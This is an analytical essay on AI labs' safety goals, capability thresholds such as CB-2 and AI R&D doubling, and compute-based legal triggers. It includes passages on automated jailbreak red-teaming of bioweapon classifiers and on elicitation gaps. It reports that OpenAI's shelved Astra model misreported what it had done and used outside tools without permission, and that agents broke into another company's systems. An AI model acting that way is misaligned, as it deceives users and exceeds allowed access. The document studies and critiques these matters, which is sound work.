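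The constitution was only one part of the alignment goal. Anthropic had also planned to check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, and to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were safe, which means attacking them to find weak points. In February it wrote that it had done several limited red-teaming exercises and would need more before it could call them thorough. In October it acknowledged that it had done this work "not as extensively as we had intended," so by its own February standard it did not meet that part of the goal.

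Anthropic ran the check on training data but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later run also flagged nothing. The data may have been clean, or the check may have been weak, particularly since the goal covered only conflicts that Claude itself could detect. Adding a few known violations to the sample would help distinguish between these explanations.

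Anthropic has not yet replaced the alignment goal. Its current roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) has dated goals for security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, but none for alignment. The same page still lists systematic alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to have in place by the time its models can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic considers that level of automation plausible as soon as early 2027.

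The two security projects did more than their descriptions called for in some ways and less in others. The September milestone for the extreme-security trial required only a list of components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. Anthropic made the list and also built prototype environments, but it did little work on the physical security that the project was supposed to include. For the other project, it built a prototype that checks live outputs against a specific set of weights, and it began signing all the output its models produce internally. That project's new name drops the word "provable" and allows methods that give high assurance without a proof, so a judge holding Anthropic to the original wording should ask whether the prototype proves anything.

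Anthropic set a much better test for its goal of finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The company committed to building an internal method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. It named the comparison in February and reported the result in October. An automated system and the human participants attacked three generations of classifiers, the filters that block help with biological weapons, using the same eight questions for each. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

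This is strong evidence because the people and the system faced the same questions and filters, but it covers less than the goal did. The February wording named chemical as well as biological weapons, and Anthropic reported results only for biological ones. The goal also concerned the participants' collective ability. If a hundred people find a hundred different weaknesses, a system that beats the best single submission may still miss most of those weaknesses. Neither version of the test could justify the title "World-class internal red-teaming," and the stated hope of staying ahead of government-backed attackers remains untested.

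Some of the other goals were almost impossible to fail. After completing a report on how long it should keep customers' data, Anthropic had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it chose the latter. Anthropic can likewise meet a policy goal due on January 15, 2027, by either publishing a proposal on the pace of AI development or explaining why it decided not to. Such a goal does at least require Anthropic to disclose its decision. If Anthropic marks the goal "completed," readers should check whether it published a proposal or an explanation.

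### Training on the test

A company can also narrow a safety goal during training without changing its wording. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models, using a test that puts a model into a fictional dilemma and records whether it misbehaves. One kind used cases much like those in the test. Another taught the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, so the model was not itself the one tempted. The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well.

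Training the model on cases like the test's fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits of its behavior. Training it to give advice cut its misbehavior on the dilemmas to about zero, even though the advice cases looked quite different from the test. Training on documents and stories also helped.

The first result resembles a problem Harpy's builders had in 1975, when their recognizer did far better on its training sentences than on new ones. If Anthropic had looked only at the test of fictional dilemmas, training on similar cases would have seemed to make the model safer in general, but separate audits showed that it had not. The advice result is more encouraging because the model had to apply what it had learned in one kind of situation to another, though the result doesn't show how far this ability extends. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that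 alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Researchers can reintroduce the problem without training on the test. If they try thirty kinds of training and keep the one that scores best, they have used the test to choose the method, and they need a new test to measure how well it works.

### A model that failed

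On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had earlier described Astra as the state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science, among other fields. The company therefore gave up a product it expected to sell, which is evidence against the idea that developers always find a way to pass their own tests.

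Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to scrap the release of a new model in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

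The previous model's score is a useful bar because it is already on record, so the company can't easily lower it afterward. But the comparison shows only whether safety has declined. If the previous model was too deceptive to release, an equally deceptive successor would still pass.

OpenAI's incentives were also unusual that autumn. Zeff notes that the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems in July. Releasing a model with known faults of the same kind could have hurt OpenAI more than canceling it. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do in a year without such incidents, with a competitor about to launch.

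News organizations disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, while the *Journal* wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release and would work on the safety of future models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. To judge whether the September decision held, an outsider would want to compare the scores of 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests of deception and permission.

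*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection would hold even if every decision so far had been right, because the public learns a company's standard only when the company chooses to explain it. Anthropic also showed restraint. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No one will be able to judge whether the pause ended at the right time unless "keep up" is defined.

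### The White House Accord's deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) On December 3 the White House announced dates for some of the commitments, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). None of the dates has arrived, so people can still ask what would count as meeting these milestones before anyone has a result to defend.

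| Due | Undertaking | The least that might count | A more demanding reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team | A new name for people who already do the work | A team with the power to hold back a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | A signed contract | An auditor who has started work and can see internal records |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls | A list of what all six companies already do | Rules that at least one of the six would fail today |

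The first undertaking may require nothing new from OpenAI, which had a head of safety systems months before the deadline. It could require more from a company whose main business is selling chips.

The word "auditor" also covers a wide range of arrangements. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and that the accord advocated similar steps. At the other extreme, an outside firm could review only documents that the company had selected. A company with either arrangement could truthfully report on December 31 that it had hired an outside auditor.

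The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin without knowing what to check. DARPA made a similar mistake in 1971, when it started the speech program before anyone had decided how to measure performance. A short gap does little harm if the auditors help test draft standards, but it does more if each company agrees on the scope of its audit first and the standards are then based on what the six contracts cover.

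### Revising a goal in the open

Companies that change their safety goals have a good reply to most of this criticism. They set the goals under great uncertainty, and sticking to a bad goal because it is written down would waste effort that could make models safer. DARPA's critics said much the same about the speech program's targets. If a simpler tool could catch more misbehavior, Anthropic's interpretability team would not have helped anyone by spending 2026 on a complete account of a model's workings.

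Google DeepMind, a rival AI laboratory, had made a similar change a year earlier. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could try to solve directly. The 2027 deadline was Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind had no similar deadline to escape. The two teams follow each other's work, so their decisions were not fully independent, but they suggest that the research itself gave both teams a reason to change.

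Anthropic also publishes versions of its scaling policy with a redline, a copy that marks every change from the previous version (Anthropic, 2026). The redline keeps Anthropic from narrowing a goal without disclosing it, but a reader who sees only that the goal is marked "completed" won't open the redline.

In its roadmap, Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute." That is the right way to tell bad revisions from good ones, but only the company knows why it revises a goal, and it has promised only to try. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the roadmap's items are "public goals" and not commitments.

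Outsiders can check when a developer changed a goal and what replaced it. Anthropic postponed the first phase of its security trial ten days before the deadline, kept the content and named the work that would come first. Its decision to retire the alignment goal is harder to defend. Anthropic retired it 18 days after it was due, with one part short of what the company had intended, and did not replace it. The company disclosed all of this, and it may well come up with a better goal. Until then, the scorecard entry should read "partly met, then dropped," which is more informative than "retired."

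## Capability thresholds that developers would rather not cross

AI developers want to announce that they have met their safety goals. They also publish safety frameworks built around lists of dangerous abilities, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A developer that finds one of these abilities in a new model takes on extra work and expense.

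Under a framework of this kind, the developer writes a capability threshold, tests a new model, judges whether the model has reached the threshold, and takes on further duties if it has. For example, Anthropic sets its lower biology threshold, CB-1, at models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For a model at that level, the company filters dangerous requests, vets the users it exempts from the filters, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and guards the weights more closely.

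Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Missing safeguards can delay a launch, and filters also block some legitimate biologists. A developer can avoid these requirements by defining the danger very narrowly, running weak tests, or rewriting the threshold as its models approach it.

### Three companies' wording on borderline models

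One hypothetical model raises the share of science graduates who can complete a known weapons recipe from 5 to 8 percent. A second finds and exploits flaws in ordinary business software, but a person has to choose the targets and run the rest of the attack. A third makes every researcher at the company that built it twice as productive, so the company's models improve about a fifth faster.

The table applies Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the "High" level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and the first level in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

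| Borderline model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | "significantly help": unclear | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices: arguable | "additional expected harm at severe scale": depends on how many people try |
| Hacking | No threshold | "automating the discovery and exploitation" of useful flaws: reached | "high impact cyber attacks": depends on the targets |
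| AI research | "double the rate of progress": not reached | a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for each researcher: probably reached | progress "substantially accelerating": unclear |

A judge applying Google DeepMind's biology wording has to forecast how many people will try, as well as test the model. The invented model adds three successes per hundred attempts, which comes to 0.3 extra successes a year if ten people try and 30 if a thousand do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording doesn't require that forecast, but their judges have to decide how much help is "significant" or "meaningful."

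OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biology against the tools available in 2021. For its higher biology threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could miss a dangerous ability that builds up over ten small steps, none of which looks significant. Fixed baselines like these prevent that problem.

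### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a test. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting." In best-of-N, testers let the model try a task N times and keep the best answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, they have the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

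An evaluation that leaves out techniques such as repeated attempts can make a model look safer than it is, and so change the verdict. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The higher figure matters for safety if an attacker can recognize a correct answer, because the attacker can then keep trying until the model produces one.

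Refusals can also hide an ability. A model that declines every question about pathogens will score zero on a pathogen test, but someone who stole its weights could train the refusals away. Testers therefore need a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

Anthropic had disclosed the missing techniques in an internal report and judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. It had also finished one round of tests three days late to give its teams time to improve their elicitation, and it later extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Better tests are a good reason for a longer interval, but a model then has twice as long to cross a threshold before the next round.

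### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to test whether a model crosses a threshold for helping novices is to give it to novices and measure what they can do. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. The group without AI models could use the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of physical laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

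Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the set, as did five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that fell just short of significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

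This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Nine people completed the core set, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have missed the effect roughly seven times in ten.

The trial also tested only novices, so it can't show what a model adds for a trained virologist or a team with money. It measured only laboratory work, but a weapons program also has to choose an agent, obtain materials and plan how to use them. The models it used were more than a year old by the time Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2.

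### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold, CB-2.

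Anthropic reserves CB-2 for models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons. Under the policy, such a model would let a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs carry out the whole job, from designing an agent to deploying it, without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would need the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

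Anthropic couldn't ask anyone to build such a weapon, so it gave teams other difficult problems. One scenario used bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from the system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with a model.

| Evidence | Finding | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility of the teams' reports | None so far above 3 out of 10 | Below the threshold |
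| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Closer to it |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) | Closer to it |
| The model's scientific judgment | "Subtle yet pervasive failures" | Below the threshold |
| Problems with the product and its tools | "Significant operational issues" | The test may understate the model |

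The evidence on judgment is the most relevant to the definition. The model cited papers only loosely related to the problem, overrated small variations on existing work, and was poor at telling which technical details mattered. A world-leading specialist is valuable largely for making these judgments well, so a model that saves a team three weeks of reading and calculation but can't tell a good idea from a bad one has not replaced the specialist.

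It is harder to say how close the model came to the threshold. Its top feasibility score was only 3 out of 10, but the quoted findings include no passing score. The graders' estimate of time saved rose by 79 percent from Opus 5.5 without changing the verdict, and there is no stated number of days that would have changed it. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major system cards, asks for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold."

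The exercise was also much smaller than the danger it represents. Participants had about 16 hours and faulty tools, while a well-funded team would have months to work around the model's weaknesses. These limits are convenient for anyone hoping for a verdict of "not reached," even if Anthropic chose them for practical reasons. The participants' own statements may err toward "reached," because people who have just finished a hard task with a tool may overestimate how much they needed it.

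Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict because he thinks there is little chance that an improvement this modest put the model over the threshold. But he expects that someone will eventually find a way around later models' characteristic failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." A developer that tests each model in a short exercise with a few teams could miss a method that a determined group discovers six months after release.

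Anthropic's September 1 *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Claude Mythos 5.1, had also placed the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that this verdict depended mostly on the model's failures of judgment and expert-level thinking in exercises with people. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task introduced in May. Exercises with people are probably the better test of judgment, but they are slow and small, and another laboratory can't easily repeat them.

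I think Anthropic reached the right verdict on Mythos 5.2. 

### Staff surveys and a factor of two

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds in 2025, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored so high on most of the automated tests for this threshold that they could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

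Employees who use a model every day know things about it that no test captures. But they also have a stake in the answer, and 16 is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of zero out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six colleagues holding the opposite view. Anthropic acknowledged the problem that month, writing that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

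The same difficulty arose with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Readers discussing Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* considered where the burden of proof should lie. A developer can ask whether the results prove that a model is equivalent to a junior researcher, or whether they rule it out. If the results are ambiguous, the answer to both questions is no, so whether the model is judged to have crossed the threshold depends on which question the developer chooses.

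By then Anthropic had a new threshold, which requires AI to have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. According to *Section 2* of online notes on the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reached that verdict because it attributed the model's faster-than-trend gains in ability to advances by human researchers.

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to automation. The policy therefore sets a low standard for showing that automation caused the doubling, but a high one for the rate itself. If models normally become 9 times as powerful in a year, as measured by the computing power and algorithms behind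 them, a doubled rate would make them 81 times as powerful.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to reach the threshold. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the increase in discoveries, or 4 to 9 times. By this estimate, a company could triple the speed of all its researchers and remain under the threshold. A threshold this strict can be defended on the grounds that rivals and attackers gain from more capable models, and faster research work matters only if it produces them.

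In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

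The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence was defensible as a report of the central estimate but misleading about the margin, and readers could not tell that from the published version.

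METR also made its own estimate from benchmark scores, internal records and interviews. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80 percent of the increase was due to AI.

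The evidence again included staff opinion. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is roughly in line with Cotra's estimate, which she calls very uncertain, that sustaining a doubled rate now requires about a tenfold increase in labor.

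Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objected to the November system card's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a phrase Cotra quotes. Two reasons to hesitate are that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger, and that METR's baseline may not be the fastest earlier period, which the policy requires. But the threshold's wording doesn't specify how to decide when the best estimate is about two and the error bars extend well to either side.

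Outsiders can't settle it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the details it removed could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason if its research is accelerating, but it means the public will see the least evidence when it most needs to know whether the threshold has been crossed.

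### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

All three companies have changed their frameworks, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs and split its AI research threshold in two | More thresholds |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, and allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
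| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and introduced roadmaps and risk reports | Looser on stopping, stronger on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Specified that "double" refers to AI progress and not to researchers' productivity | Settled on the harder reading |
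| May 2026 | Anthropic | Reworded CB-2 | Mixed |

The April clarification was probably fair, though it looks suspicious because it ruled out the reading that Anthropic would have met sooner. The February wording had described compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year," which most people would take to mean progress. Anthropic also made the change openly, publishing its explanation and crediting readers with noticing the ambiguity.

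The May revision of CB-2 is harder to judge. In March 2025 the corresponding threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state program. The current one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for rare experts. A model that halved the work of a state laboratory might meet the first wording but would not meet the second if the laboratory still needed a leading specialist. But the new wording specifies the team, the missing expert and the scale of harm, so two judges are more likely to agree on a verdict.

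ConductAtlas, which analyzes company policies, reports that Anthropic called the May change a clarification and applied the arguments from earlier system cards to the new wording without redoing the analysis. Anthropic made the change on May 26, two days before it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In 2025, it had also revised the security standard eight days before using it. The timing doesn't prove a motive in either case. A company could remove the suspicion by judging the next model under both wordings and publishing both results.

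The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to bringing risks down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, which could mean pausing. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally," but promises to follow them in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

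Anthropic's reason for removing the commitment is that the public's safety depends on every developer. If one company stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research or influence the field. This is a real problem, and a commitment that makes the world more dangerous is a bad one. But every company in the race can make the same argument, citing the others as its reason to continue. Anthropic conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen," so it removed the commitment before any competitor had forced it to choose.

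On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The organizers cited the February decision among their reasons and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced its pause in the general release of new advanced models. It had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The November pause shows that the company will sometimes stop without a commitment to do so, but the lack of a commitment also leaves it free to resume whenever it chooses.

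The rewrite may have made honest verdicts easier by making their consequences less burdensome. Crossing Anthropic's AI research threshold now leads mostly to security projects, monitoring and outside review, some of which are already under way. That may help explain why Anthropic could tell investors that it was close to the threshold. For the same reason, a finding that the threshold has been crossed now protects the public less than it would have under the old policy.

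Disclosure has not always met the new standard either. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the first risk report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. By August Anthropic had raised its rating to "low." *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the second report, finds that Anthropic was noticeably less confident even in this rating, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

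### Safeguards applied before a threshold

Companies have also acted before they were sure they had to. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had reached the threshold for them, as gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* notes. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The novice trial, which ran that summer, suggests that both companies acted early.

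Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its policy would have required the report if the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic said its policy, which has no cyber threshold, did not require this. Because the decision cost Anthropic sales of its best model, it is stronger evidence of restraint than the early use of a safeguard the company had already built.

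*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses another of these cases to propose that frameworks add warning levels below the main threshold, based on how far a model has removed particular obstacles to making a weapon. Anthropic added protections against new biological weapons to Claude Mythos 5 although it had judged the model to be below CB-2. Developers are therefore making important decisions in uncertain cases that no written rule covers. Google DeepMind already uses an alert of this kind, and in 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert for cyberattacks but not the threshold itself.

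Extra levels would give a developer more thresholds to dispute, and it could define those strictly too. But it would have less reason to deny an early warning than a full crossing, because admitting the warning would have milder consequences. Outsiders would then learn how quickly a model was approaching the main threshold.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he takes such documents seriously but "no longer" literally, "in either direction." If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. If a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the developer to act anyway. He would still like companies to honor a threshold they think shouldn't count. If a company follows its framework only when it agrees with the result, outsiders can learn little from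 the framework about what the company will do when they disagree.

Safeguards also need checking after a company concedes that a threshold applies. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap affected the protections for CB-1, a threshold the company had accepted its models had reached.

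## Legal triggers: computing power, definitions and discretion

A company that publishes a capability threshold also decides whether its models have reached it. If lawmakers want duties to apply regardless of the company's judgment, they need a condition that someone else can check. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York chose the amount of computation used to train a model. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with less computation than the threshold in the California and New York laws.

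### Estimating training computation

Lawmakers favor computation as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins, without testing the model. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, since training a model above it costs many millions of dollars. In 2023, when officials began writing these rules, the models that had used the most computation were generally the most capable. President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an executive order that October. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same threshold.

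The usual estimate uses N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

C ≈ 6 × N × D

To predict each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, popularized this rule. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used.

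In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time, and that Anthropic trained them on 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. Training would then take 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about three-quarters of the American threshold. Nesov adjusted the guess to fit Anthropic's disclosure, so it illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't confirm the disclosure.

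This total covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose the developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Suppose also that a larger "teacher" model wrote a third of the pretraining text. The teacher uses a trillion parameters at a time and was itself trained on 60 trillion tokens. These additions are hypothetical, but developers do use computing power in each of these ways.

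| What the developer counts | Adds (× 10²⁵) | Running total (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Reinforcement learning: adjusting the model | 2.70 | 9.99 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing the attempts | 0.90 | 10.89 |
| Teacher writing 9 trillion tokens | 1.80 | 12.69 |
| Training the teacher | 36.00 | 48.69 |

Counting the model's own attempts moves the developer's total from just below 10²⁶ operations to clearly above it. Counting the teacher's training almost quadruples the total. That would be excessive if the teacher had helped train fifty models, because the same operations would be counted fifty times. But if the teacher's training is left out, a developer can give a small model much of a large one's ability and still report a small total.

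### What the three laws count

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| What counts | All training, including fine-tuning and generated data | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Close to California's definition since amendments in 2026 |
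| Company size | No minimum | Heaviest duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | Same revenue figure |
| Who can change the number | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

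The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its benchmark results or how many people use it. This power matters more as training becomes more efficient, though the Commission has to find such a model without a notification from its developer.

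California has no equivalent power. State officials cannot declare a model a frontier model based on its capabilities if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

For the invented model above, a European official would count about 12.7 × 10²⁵ operations, far over the EU's threshold. A Californian official would probably count 10.9 × 10²⁵, since generating attempts is part of reinforcement learning. A developer that wanted to stay below California's threshold could argue for 9.99 × 10²⁵. California's definition doesn't mention text written by another model or the training of a teacher model. New York legislators did address teacher models in the bill they passed in June 2025, which covered a smaller model trained to imitate a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought New York's definitions much closer to California's.

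CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's law, notes that disputes over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. Each row in the table of operations would exempt some companies and cover others, which helps explain these delays.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably fewer. Some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier. backslashN reports that McCandlish said the figure includes reinforcement learning, but it remains unclear whether it also includes the computing power used for generated text and teacher models. Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since the disclosure covers only "most"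 models.

For a Claude model that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations, the main duties would fall out like this:

| Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| EU: notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights | Yes |
| California: publish a transparency report on release | No |
| California: cover the model in a published safety framework | No |
| California: report a critical safety incident involving the model within 15 days | No |
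| California: protect employees who report catastrophic dangers | Yes, if the company has trained or started training any model above 10²⁶ |
| New York, from January: publish safety documents and report incidents within 72 hours | No |

Anthropic publishes a system card for its models anyway, so its customers might not notice a difference. But neither state requires a company to publish anything about a model of this size.

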